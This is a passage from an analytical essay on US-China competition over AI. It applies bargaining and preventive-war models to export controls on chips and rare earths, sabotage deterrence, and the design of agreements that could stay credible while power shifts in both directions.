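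Ordinary diplomacy explains many of the delays just as well. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said both sides might want to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. AI and chip controls are much more contentious. A farm deal would also help Trump in agricultural states after his party's losses in the midterm elections. Leaders who meet four times in a year also have a reason to save some announcements for the next meeting. The balance of power will hardly change between November and January, so neither government can gain much strength by leaving tariffs until January.

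American politics could also explain the lack of binding rules on AI. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes a Congress that is divided over AI regulation and has not acted. A president who cannot easily get limits through Congress would struggle to promise them to another government. The two sides also have not yet defined an AI incident, which they would need to do before they could agree on much more. Not all Chinese observers see delay as a contest. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

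Strategic waiting is most plausible as an explanation for the American refusal to limit frontier AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But he also said that people were warning about "things that won't happen", which suggests another explanation. A president who believes that has no reason to accept limits, whether the American lead is growing or shrinking. If the lead reached the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, the government's behavior would help distinguish the two explanations, because it would start to negotiate limits if it had been waiting for better terms but not if it thought the dangers were imaginary.

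## How each side tries to slow the other, and the risk of attack

While the two governments wait, they also interfere with each other's progress. The United States limits China's access to advanced chips, and China limits exports of minerals that American industry needs. Governments and companies decide whether to build data centers, chip factories and power stations, and a rival can try to stop them. The bargaining models so far leave this out, because in them a shift in power happens to both states, which can only adjust to it or fight.

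### When a state chooses to become stronger

*Known Unknowns* (2014), by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, explains what difference this makes. It considers a state that could start a weapons programme large enough to shift the balance of power sharply, and a rival that would rather fight than let it finish. If the rival can see the programme, it will attack before the weapons are ready. The state knows this, so it never starts, and the threat of war prevents the shift without any fighting. A programme too small to be worth a war goes ahead in peace.

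Secrecy changes this result. A state that can hide its programme may try to finish before anyone notices, and a rival that knows this may attack on suspicion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival would lose 10 if the programme were finished and 2 if it attacked. It then gains by attacking once it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that the programme exists. Suspicion tends to settle at that level, because the rival would certainly attack if the state armed more often, and would have no reason to attack if the state never armed, which would make a secret programme safe. So four out of five attacks on suspicion hit a state with no programme. If better weapons reduce the rival's loss from attacking to 1, nine out of ten do. Debs and Monteiro reach the same general conclusion, that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming.

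Their main case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The United States invaded after ambiguous evidence of weapons programmes and found no active nuclear programme. The Bush administration also had other motives, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the theory than as a test of it.

China's growth in manufacturing and electricity is easy to see, but Washington could not credibly threaten war over a power station that mostly supplies homes and factories. AI progress is harder to observe. Satellites can spot a large data center, but they can't show whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Training methods leave even fewer traces, and these methods matter more now that companies can train record-setting models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If AI progress depends increasingly on methods, it will become harder to observe, and governments will act more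 on suspicion.

### Interference short of war

A declining state can also slow its rival with measures much less destructive than war. The political scientist Peter Schram calls this "hassling" and shows that it can solve the commitment problem. In the earlier two-period example, the declining state's chance of winning fell from 0.8 to 0.2, and war was worth 1.4 to it while the best peace was worth 1.3. If restrictions kept its later chance at 0.4 but wasted 0.05 of the first period's benefit, the best peace would be worth 0.95 in the first period and 0.5 in the second, or 1.45 in total, and the declining state would no longer prefer war. The rising state could also be better off with the restrictions, because it would get at least 0.5 instead of 0.2 from the war it would otherwise have faced.

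American chip controls resemble hassling, because their purpose is to keep China from catching up. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and that the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". The first broad controls followed three weeks later. China's mineral controls instead use an existing industrial advantage to extract concessions, and they slow American AI only indirectly, if at all.

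| Date | American restrictions | Chinese restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the best AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment | |
| August 2023 | | Licences for gallium and germanium |
| October 2023 | Wider limits, covering chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China | |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory and more equipment | A day later, a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
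| April 2025 | Licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, a decision reversed in July | Licences for seven rare earths |
| September and October 2025 | Restrictions on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, later suspended | Five more rare earths, and foreign goods containing Chinese ones, later suspended |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers | |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting American chips abroad | Suspensions extended to January 2027 |

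### What the chip controls have achieved

The 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia then designed the H800, which had slower links but could do almost as much arithmetic as the banned H100, and sold it in China for several months in 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips. Washington closed this gap in the rule in October 2023. V3 is better evidence of the gap than of the controls having failed, though people often cite it as proof that they did.

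Another gap was that Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips but could rent them over the internet from data centers in Malaysia or elsewhere. The rule of 16 November 2026 requires overseas data centers that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). It also requires new licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington considers likely routes for diverting chips. Companies have 90 days to obtain licences for pending sales (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). It is too early to know whether the rule works.

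The controls have clearly reduced China's supply of compute, as Huawei's loss of foreign processors and memory shows. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. There is much less evidence that the controls have slowed Chinese models, which are still only months behind American ones. Chinese models might have been closer, or even ahead, with unrestricted chips, but nobody can test this.

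The controls also gave China more reason to build its own chip industry. Its spending on chipmaking equipment rose from about 28 billion dollars in 2022 to about 50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. Some of this was stockpiling ahead of further restrictions. Chinese regulators have discouraged companies from buying the weaker chips that Nvidia may still sell them, which leaves more of the market to Huawei. But Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, so it would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. So far, the controls seem to have hurt Chinese chipmaking more by cutting off foreign suppliers than they helped it by creating demand. That could change in the 2030s if China's new factories succeed.

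In the three-period example, a slower Chinese rise after the American peak removed the danger of war, while a higher peak increased it. Chip controls could both slow the rise and raise the peak. If, with controls, the American share peaked at 0.80 and then fell only to 0.50, the two war values at the peak would add up to 10.60 out of a total of 10, compared with 10.05 without controls. The current controls may do more to raise the peak than to slow China's later rise, because China's supply of new chips will probably be weakest around 2027 or 2028 and recover in the 2030s. They could therefore increase the American lead and make its later loss steeper.

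### What the mineral controls have achieved

China's rare-earth rules of October 2025 copied a method Washington had long used for chips. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export some products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Beijing also said it would review exports case by case if they were meant for making advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses, which tied its industrial leverage to the AI competition.

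China soon suspended these rules, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. China still requires the licences it introduced in April 2025 for seven rare earths. These include dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers use in magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

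The clearest effect has been on American policy. In July 2025 Washington lifted recent limits on selling chip-design software to China after Beijing agreed to speed up rare-earth licences. Fear of retaliation may also have delayed later measures. Officials disagreed over why the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News, Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" in relations. This is only one remark about one case, but it suggests China's industrial weight can protect its access to American technology.

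The mineral controls do not seem to have slowed American AI, since developers still brought record amounts of data center capacity online in 2025.

Some buyers found ways around the controls. In July 2025 Reuters reported unusually large American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico after China banned direct sales, which suggests Chinese antimony was reaching the United States through other countries. Others are developing new sources. The Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The Australian company Lynas began producing dysprosium in Malaysia. But MP's large new magnet factory is not due to open until 2028, and Chinese companies still refine most of the world's rare earths.

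Both kinds of control lose value as the target finds substitutes, and using either one makes the target search harder. A government that expects this has reason to use its leverage while it lasts, but also reason not to alarm the other side by using it too soon. In November 2026 China chose restraint. It threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Yet on 24 November, eight days after the rule appeared, news came that Beijing would keep its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony suspended for two more months. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) gives the new deadline as 27 January.

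### Why a rising state might keep a costly barrier

Liu and Wen (2021) argue in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* that a rising state may leave trade barriers in place, even when removing them would make both countries richer, because a smaller market gives the declining state less reason to start a trade war.

In one model, a rising and a declining state divide the gains from trade in every period. The rising state can remove a barrier that shrinks those gains, but cannot put it back. The declining state can accept the division it is offered or start a trade war, for example with an embargo or prohibitive tariffs. The winner of a trade war takes all later gains, and the declining state's chance of winning falls after the first period. If a trade war starts while the barrier is in place, the barrier becomes permanent and the winner gets only the reduced gains.

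Suppose the open market is worth 1 per period and future benefits lose a fifth of their value each period, so the total is worth 5 today. The declining state's chance of winning a trade war falls from 0.60 in the first period to 0.45 in the next, and a trade war costs each side 0.5 once. If the rising state opens the market at once, the declining state expects 0.60 × 5 − 0.5 = 2.5 from a trade war now. A trade war next period would be worth 0.45 × 5 − 0.5 = 1.75 to it then. In peace, it can therefore count on at most the full first-period benefit plus the discounted value of that later war, or 1 + 0.8 × 1.75 = 2.4. Because this is less than 2.5, it starts the trade war now.

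If a barrier reduces the market's value by a fifth, a trade war is worth 0.60 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.9 to the declining state, while the best peace is worth 0.8 + 0.8 × 1.75 = 2.2, so it keeps the peace. The rising state opens the market in the second period, when the shift is over and neither state has a preventive motive. It ends up with 2.9, compared with 1.5 if it had opened the market immediately and faced a trade war. The barrier lowers the two states' combined payoff by 0.2 but prevents a trade war that would have lowered it by 1.0.

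A barrier works only if it is high enough to deter the declining state and the rising state prefers the temporary loss to fighting over a larger market. It is pointless if the shift in power is too small to cause a trade war. Unlike hassling, the barrier does not slow the shift.

Liu and Wen apply this to the decades after 1972, when China grew but remained hard to trade with, and Washington had little to gain from a trade war. Trade expanded rapidly after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, but the Trump administration did not start a trade war until 2018. Other things also changed, including the end of the Soviet threat, the speed of China's rise and American hopes that China would become democratic. These changes all support the same prediction, so we cannot tell from this case how much the trade barriers mattered.

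The model fits the wider trade relationship better than chips. Under the model, Beijing could have a reason to keep part of its market closed even if that slows its own growth, because Washington has less to win when the shared market is smaller. China keeps most American AI services out, but censorship and the protection of domestic companies explain that without any fear of a trade war.

### Would either side use force or sabotage?

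In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Karl Mueller of RAND defines a preventive attack as a state's use of armed force, or associated means such as cyberattacks, to weaken an adversary before an expected conflict. Export controls don't meet his definition, but they are preventive action in the broader sense used here.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios in which the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) might lead to war. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance on a broad range of tasks. They think the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

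Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from a later version of the paper. Leaders would consider how power is likely to shift, how well an attack would work, what they would lose by attacking, and whether conflict is inevitable anyway. Conflict here includes extreme demands by a rival that has become stronger. The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages, and a lasting lead for whichever country gets it first. It is lower if AI spreads slowly enough for others to catch up.

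Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, by contrast, argue that the United States and China already live under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI alone. They think sabotage is easy enough for the threat to deter such bids, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attack. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, such a bid is a visible investment that a credible threat prevents.

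It is doubtful that an AI project would be visible enough, and the threat of attack credible enough, for the proposal to work. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is a RAND evaluation of the proposal. A later essay by one of the three, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence on a rival's progress probably would not be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

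If governments lack the ability to sabotage each other's AI projects, both deterrence and attack are less likely. Poor intelligence about those projects also weakens deterrence, but a government might still attack on suspicion. So if sabotage became easier while AI projects remained hard to observe, it would be a better deterrent but could also lead to more attacks on projects that posed no serious threat.

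Sabotage may only delay a project and lead the people running it to continue in secret. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein greatly expanded a secret nuclear weapons programme. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the attack helped cause this expansion. AI research would probably be easier to hide than a nuclear programme, though a large training run needs many chips. Sabotage could still matter if the race is close and the delays are frequent.

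In 1963 and 1964 the Kennedy and Johnson administrations studied attacks on China's nuclear facilities to keep it from getting the bomb. An American envoy sounded out Moscow about acting together, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested. Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. One State Department study had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change too little to justify the political costs and military risks. The decision supports Burdette and Demelash's low estimate, because the United States held back even though China was far weaker than it is today and could not retaliate against American cities. But if American officials had believed that the bomb would let China dominate Asia, they might have decided differently.

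### What leaders believe

Mueller argues that the speed of AI progress matters less for deterrence than what decision-makers believe about it. Even if Fearon is right that AI cannot remove the danger of nuclear retaliation, a leader who thinks a rival is about to remove it might attack. A government could also ignore a real danger because it does not believe the danger exists.

Policymakers' disbelief in very powerful AI may be making an attack less likely at present. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss such AI as science fiction while they have no concrete evidence of it. This could lead them to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI, but it also gives them less reason to attack a rival. That might change if they saw clear evidence that the other side's leading AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States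 accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, so leaders might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

Such evidence is starting to appear in public. METR, for example, found that Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast as before. Mueller wrote in 2025 that he did not expect AGI before the 2030s and that countries would need more than a few years to integrate it. Many forecasters now expect AGI sooner than that. If he is still right about integration, leaders may become convinced that AI is decisive years before it has much effect on the military balance, and might then attack over a threat that is still distant or doubtful.

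Two chapters published alongside Mueller's disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when rivals can misjudge each other, and that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage worries that speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Debs and Monteiro's model supports Kreps's concern about ambiguity. But peace in that model comes from seeing what a rival is doing, and a faster race leaves less time to find out.

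Mueller also says that Chinese leaders may have no interest in attacking. If they have chosen to "fast follow", an attack would damage the source of the ideas they want to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for its adversaries' new capabilities, without trying to restrict the pace of progress. Greater resilience would make an attack less effective and so less tempting, even for a leader who has misjudged the threat.

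### One dangerous period or two

A declining state has less reason to fight if it expects to recover. In the three-period example, China's share of bargaining power falls from 0.45 to 0.30 at the American peak, then rises to 0.55. Fighting in the first period is worth 3.5 to China. Waiting is worth about 5.2 if China receives half of the good in the first period and a share that matches its strength after that, provided the United States does not attack. If China's bargaining power stayed at 0.30, waiting would be worth only 3.2, and Washington would have to give China 80 percent of the good in the first period to make peace as attractive as war.

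But as China recovers, the United States is expected to fall from 0.70 to 0.45, which gives it a reason to fight at its peak. An attack then would reduce China's payoff from waiting to 2.3, so China does better by striking first only if it thinks the chance of an American attack is above about 59 percent. Crossed trends can thus create two dangerous periods, one before the peak, when China may fear what is coming, and one at the peak, when the United States may fear its own decline.

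Whether the hope of recovery outweighs the fear of decline depends largely on how much each side would lose by fighting. If each side lost 0.15 per period from war instead of 0.10, China could prevent an American attack by conceding the whole benefit of the second period and half of the good from then on. China would still expect about 4.6, compared with 3.0 from attacking at once. Two nuclear powers would expect to lose far more than this in a full-scale war, so for them the hope of recovery should usually be stronger. They would lose much less from export bans and sabotage, so these could be tempting in both periods.

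Burdette and Demelash's scenarios suggest that the second period is more dangerous, since they think an attack to preserve a monopoly is more likely than an attack to prevent one. The record since 2022 is consistent with that, though it involves trade restrictions and not force. The United States has acted mainly to preserve a lead it already had. China has followed many of the American restrictions with restrictions of its own, then suspended some of its own in return for concessions, as a government might if it expected its position to improve. But the two periods could overlap if Beijing came to believe that the United States could soon use its lead while Washington believed it was about to lose that lead.

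## What agreements could hold while power is shifting both ways

A state that fears its rival's growth can also make concessions to keep the peace. Under appeasement, it makes a series of small concessions that grow as the rival does. Under a grand bargain, it offers one generous division of the disputed good, which lasts as long as the rival refrains from further arming. Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025) show in *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts* that a grand bargain can leave the declining state better off than appeasement, even though it gives away more at the start.

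### Why one generous offer can be cheaper

Like Debs and Monteiro, Frendem and colleagues treat the rising state's growth in power as a choice. In each period the rising state can spend money on a round of arming, which immediately lowers its rival's chance of winning a war, or spend it at home. The declining state sees every round before deciding whether to fight or propose a division.

Under appeasement, the declining state offers just enough each time to avoid war. A war would settle the dispute and let the rising state stop paying for weapons. If the rising state accepts peace, it will pay for another round of arming in the next period, so it wants compensation for that too. Over a long rise, these payments add up, and war can become preferable to peace even if each round shifts power only slightly.

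Suppose, with invented numbers, that the declining state has a 0.50 chance of winning a war and that each round of arming lowers it by 0.02, so the rise takes 25 rounds. Each round reduces the rising state's payoff by 0.06. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.02 in every period from its start. The good yields 1 per period and the discount factor is 0.9, so the total is worth 10 today and a war wastes 0.40 in all. Compensation for 12 future rounds of arming is worth 0.387 today, slightly less than the war would waste, but compensation for 13 is worth 0.403, which is slightly more. After the first round, 24 remain, so the declining state prefers to fight.

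| Outcome | Worth to the declining state | Worth to the rising state |
|---|---|---|
| Appeasement through all 25 rounds | 4.50 | 4.94 |
| War after the first round | 4.60 | 4.94 |
| Grand bargain before any arming | 4.80 to 5.06 | 4.94 to 5.20 |

A grand bargain avoids both the war and the spending on weapons, so both states can do better. But the rising state could accept the generous offer and arm anyway. By the time the declining state notices, that round of arming has already shifted power, and a war cannot reverse it. The threat of war is still credible because war would prevent later rounds, and the declining state would rather fight than make concessions for them. In the example, this works only if the two states strike the bargain before the rising state has armed 12 times. After that, too few rounds remain to justify a war. The rising state can also threaten to start arming again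 if the declining state cuts the offer.

War and a grand bargain both stop power from shifting, so they become attractive under the same conditions. The theory therefore cannot predict which will occur, which may help explain why expected power shifts account for so little of the variation in conflict.

The model's threat depends on war costing little compared with arming, a requirement that is hard for the United States and China to meet. In the example, a round of arming costs 0.06, while war costs the two sides a combined 0.04 per period. Nuclear powers would expect a war to cost far more, so an embargo is a more plausible threat.

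For an agreement to hold, the rising state also has to be able to stop rising. China could build fewer missiles, but its factories and power stations would still add to its latent power. Frendem and colleagues find that a fixed bargain survives some growth of this kind, and that the declining state can offset more of it with new alliances or better weapons. In the example, the two sides have to renegotiate even the most generous bargain once power shifts by more than 2.6 percentage points. By comparison, the American share in the three-period example of crossed trends rose by 15 points and then fell by 25.

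### Britain and Russia in Central Asia, 1869–1907

Frendem and colleagues apply their theory to the long rivalry between Britain and Russia in Central Asia. Russia turned towards the region after losing the Crimean War in 1856, and British officials feared for India. They knew Russia would struggle to supply a full invasion, but a rebellion in 1857 had shown how fragile British rule was, and even a small Russian force might upset it.

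For about three decades Britain made small concessions to Russia, with agreements in 1873, 1885 and 1895. In March 1885 Russian troops defeated an Afghan force at Panjdeh, although Britain had committed to defending Afghanistan. Prime Minister William Gladstone asked Parliament for emergency funds in case of war but kept negotiating. In the agreement that September, Russia kept Panjdeh and gave up Zulfiqar, another disputed place on the border. The agreement did not limit Russian troops or railways, and the two countries soon had another crisis over a different part of the Afghan border.

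Railways made the Russian threat to India grow faster. A line reached Tashkent in 1898, and Russia planned to extend it to the Afghan border, which would let Russia supply a very large army there. In 1902 Edward Grey, the future foreign secretary, considered resisting Russia everywhere, settling all the Asian disputes together, or conceding one point at a time. He preferred a general settlement if Russia would agree to one. He called piecemeal concessions "intolerable" because Britain gave way in the end and earned only hostility for it. Lord Hamilton, the minister responsible for India, thought Russia's position would improve with time and that delay would bring Britain worse terms.

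In October 1904 a Russian fleet on its way to Asia mistakenly fired on British fishing boats at Dogger Bank in the North Sea. Several British ministers wanted war, and the Royal Navy prepared to intercept the fleet at Gibraltar. The foreign secretary, Lord Lansdowne, ended the crisis by obtaining an apology and compensation.

The Anglo-Russian Convention of 1907 covered Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet. Britain accepted a Russian sphere of influence in northern Persia, and Russia promised not to seek a port on the Indian Ocean or build railways in the British sphere. Russia later dropped a planned railway to the Afghan border. The Russian foreign minister told the British that any Russian action in Afghanistan would be an act of war.

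The case fits the theory well in one respect. Once officials expected Russia's threat to grow quickly, they mostly stopped defending small concessions and argued about war and a general settlement. But Britain also wanted Russian help against Germany, and Japan had just defeated Russia. How well the bargain held is also unclear. The historian Jennifer Siegel argues in *Endgame* (2002) that the rivalry continued, above all in Persia, and that the convention was in serious trouble by 1914. The Soviet government renounced the tsar's treaties in 1918, so nobody can know how long the convention would have lasted.

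Russia's defeat also makes the case a partial precedent for crossed trends. Britain was temporarily in a stronger position, but its officials expected Russia to recover and keep growing. Britain used that period to get a lasting agreement, and the United States might try to do the same when its advantage in AI is at its peak.

### Promises that come due at different times

When each state is rising on one measure, each can threaten to withhold something the other needs. The United States can withhold chips, and China can withhold minerals. These threats can make an agreement self-enforcing, because either government can respond to a breach without a court or an inspector. But the United States is most tempted to break the agreement when its AI lead peaks, while China is tempted later, once it no longer needs what the United States supplies.

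Suppose that from 2027 to 2036 Washington lets Chinese companies buy an agreed number of advanced chips every year, and Beijing guarantees American firms a supply of rare earths. Deliveries are small and frequent, so neither side gains much by taking one and giving nothing back. The United States gains 3 units a year from the rare earths. In most years it loses 1 by selling the chips, but in 2029 and 2030 it loses 6, because its AI lead peaks then and it most wants to keep China behind. China gains 3 a year from the chips until 2032 and only 1 after that, because by then it makes its own. It loses 2 a year in leverage by guaranteeing the rare earths.

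| Years | American net gain per year | Chinese net gain per year | Tempted to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 2 | 1 | Neither |
| 2029–2030 | −3 | 1 | United States |
| 2031–2032 | 2 | 1 | Neither |
| 2033–2036 | 2 | −1 | China |
| 2033–2036, if the United States also cuts tariffs | 1 | 1 | Neither |

If Washington trusted Beijing to deliver until 2036, it would accept a loss of 6 during the peak to gain 12 afterwards. But it can see that China will have no reason to continue after 2032, so it can count on only two good years after the peak. Those are worth 4, less than the loss of 6, so Washington stops selling chips at the start of 2029. The agreement ends four years before China's expected breach in 2033, even though China would have been happy to continue in 2029.

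A later American concession can save the agreement. If Washington also promises tariff cuts from 2033 that are worth 2 a year to China and cost the United States 1, China gains from staying to the end. The United States can then expect to gain 8 after the peak, which more than makes up for the 6 it loses, so it keeps selling chips in 2029.

The agreement could still fail if American firms found other suppliers. If Chinese rare earths were then worth only 2 a year to them after 2030, the United States would expect a gain of just 2 after the peak, even with the agreement's tariff cuts, so it would again stop in 2029. This kind of exchange therefore works best when both sides remain dependent on each other, which both are trying to avoid.

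Many people in Washington would also reject the exchange from the start. *Will Trump Give Away the Farm in Beijing*, from the American think tank Third Way, argues that the government should strengthen its export controls and never trade advanced chips or AI for short-term deals. In the example, this implies that selling chips would do more harm than any later Chinese concession could make up for.

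### How Washington could make a promise of restraint credible

The United States would be most tempted to break a promise at its AI peak, which is the power shift problem. Patell and Guest also describe a "type shift" problem: the people in charge may change, or may want different things once they have far more power. If the peak comes after January 2029, a new president would have to keep a promise made by a predecessor.

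In their simplest model, a rival accepts some risk that a restrained government will turn aggressive. It doesn't attack if that risk is no greater than its loss from a preventive war divided by its loss from being dominated. If China would lose 20 from the war and 100 from domination, it would hold back as long as it put the risk at 20 percent or less. An American promise can therefore leave some doubt, but it has to be more reliable the more China would lose from domination.

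Governments often try to prove their intentions by making a sacrifice. Patell and Guest show that this does not help if the sacrifice is the same whether or not the government later keeps its word. An aggressive government would make it too, and would have even more reason to, because avoiding a preventive war gives it the chance to dominate later. For a promise to be credible, the government must lose something by breaking it. A public pledge puts its reputation at risk, but a state that has become dominant may care little about that.

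A promise is more reliable if the United States would lose a deposit by breaking it. Patell and Guest suggest keeping a large number of American AI chips in a country that Washington does not control. American companies could still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to strike two targets at once.

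To deter even an aggressive government, the penalty must be at least as large as its gain from breaking the promise. In the three-period example, war at the American peak was worth 6.0 to the United States, and the best peace China could credibly offer was worth 5.95, so a penalty of 0.05 would be enough. If the two countries instead divided the good equally from then on, peace would be worth 5.0 and the penalty would have to be 1.0. A division more generous to the United States reduces the deposit Washington would have to put at risk. No plausible deposit would be enough if AI gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage. A sum that looks enormous today could also seem trivial to a country that AI had made much richer.

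Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make an attack on a rival's survival impossible instead of harmful to the attacker. The United States might build AI systems that reliably refuse to help with such an attack, or weapons that work only after an enemy has struck. China would have to verify that the known systems have these limits and that no secret systems exist without them. It would also need to know that the restricted systems could not help build unrestricted successors. Nobody can yet provide that assurance. Nearer-term measures, such as requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, are easier to adopt but also easier to reverse.

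Agreements are easier in one way when power is shifting in both directions, because China might need American restraint only until its own position improves. As Patell and Guest suggest, Washington could therefore get its deposit back a fixed number of years after reaching some level of AI capability, which would give China time to recover. But their paper covers only American promises and leaves mutual ones to later research. In the three-period example, Washington would also want some assurance about how China would use its strength after the peak, which would have to last much longer.

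### Relying less on trust

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He does not expect such a promise to achieve much on its own, so he would combine it with better intelligence on Chinese AI, continued American investment and, above all, resilience. Resilience here means making data centers harder to attack and better preparing hospitals, power grids and other services for accidents and misuse.

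Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and in some fields long before others. In that case, neither government would face a single moment when it had to attack or accept defeat. His argument is strongest for weapons and industry, where new discoveries still need testing and production, but it looks weaker for AI research itself. Mazarr wrote in February 2026, before METR reported the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A government that expects this acceleration to continue may believe that a decisive moment is near.

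Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy requires no agreement. They draw on changes that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable, and want Washington to put avoiding disaster first, however AI develops. This is useful under crossed trends because neither government has to know who will be ahead in 2030. Resilience also discourages an attack whether the rival fears being overtaken or losing its lead.

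But resilience can make verification harder. Mazarr's methods for protecting AI infrastructure include hiding it and spreading it out. If China did the same, American inspectors would have more trouble checking any limit on Chinese computing power, and each government would have more reason to suspect the other of running a secret project.

### Agreements that allow for change

Two rivals can also address the commitment problem by limiting the sources of their power. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) examines this remedy. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets, and the United States scrapped old and unfinished battleships. In the eighteenth century, France kept its navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. Such limits are harder to agree on when the source of power is also valuable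 in itself, and Chadefaux's example is China's economic growth. They can also fail when the rising state is less patient than the declining one, or when it needs its strength against a third country. A cap on AI chips would resemble a cap on battleships, since inspectors can count both. But the United States could not expect China to cap its economy in return, and neither country could give up what its researchers know.

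If both trends continue, an agreement needs some way to adapt to them. Short agreements with fixed renewal dates do this and require little trust beyond the next date. Washington and Beijing already handle tariffs and minerals this way. But the date determines who renegotiates from strength. In the three-period example, an equal division is worth 5.9 to 7.7 to the United States if it expires at a usable American peak, but only about 4.6 if both sides keep it until the peak has passed. The two governments would therefore have good reason to argue about the expiry date, even if they agreed on everything else. An agreement that expires at the peak also does nothing to calm China's fear of that moment. The Washington Naval Treaty could first expire at the end of 1936, and Japan, which wanted a fleet as large as the American one, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

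Another design adjusts the terms automatically as capabilities change, giving each state what its current strength could obtain so that neither has a reason to break the agreement. The three-period example shows why this fails at a steep peak. Suppose the terms follow American bargaining power exactly, from 55 to 70 and then 45 percent. At the peak, keeping the agreement is worth 0.70 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.75 to the United States, while war is worth 6.0. The terms reflect its present strength but do not compensate it for the coming decline. The agreement would hold only if war reduced each side's payoff by at least 0.225 per period instead of 0.10, which is plausible for a full-scale war but much less so for sabotage or an embargo.

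The governments would also have to agree on what to measure, which would be hard because different measures put different countries ahead. Whatever formula they chose would affect their behaviour. If it rewarded strength, both would build more, which is the same waste that appeasement causes. If it restricted whichever country was ahead, each would have a reason to hide its best models. Counting chips would be the most practical approach, but as training methods improve, the number of chips becomes a less reliable measure of what a country's AI can do.

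Agreements that cover several issues hold up better when power is shifting both ways, because a gain on one issue can make up for a loss on another. The later tariff cuts did this in the chips-for-minerals exchange, and the earlier two-issue example showed how much both sides can gain when their priorities differ. But a dispute over one issue can bring down the whole agreement. *The Downside of Tactical Issue Linkage* (Drezner 2026) discusses this problem after President Trump described a 14-billion-dollar arms sale to Taiwan as a bargaining chip with Xi. Once Washington treats a security commitment as negotiable, Taiwan and American allies have less reason to rely on it.

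When each country is gaining in a different kind of power, the most workable agreement is probably a small package whose parts expire on different dates. The country at its peak could then reopen only part of the package, and would risk losing the rest. The package would still need to compensate the United States for its expected decline, because no choice of dates removes the motive which that decline creates.

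### One grand bargain or separate deals

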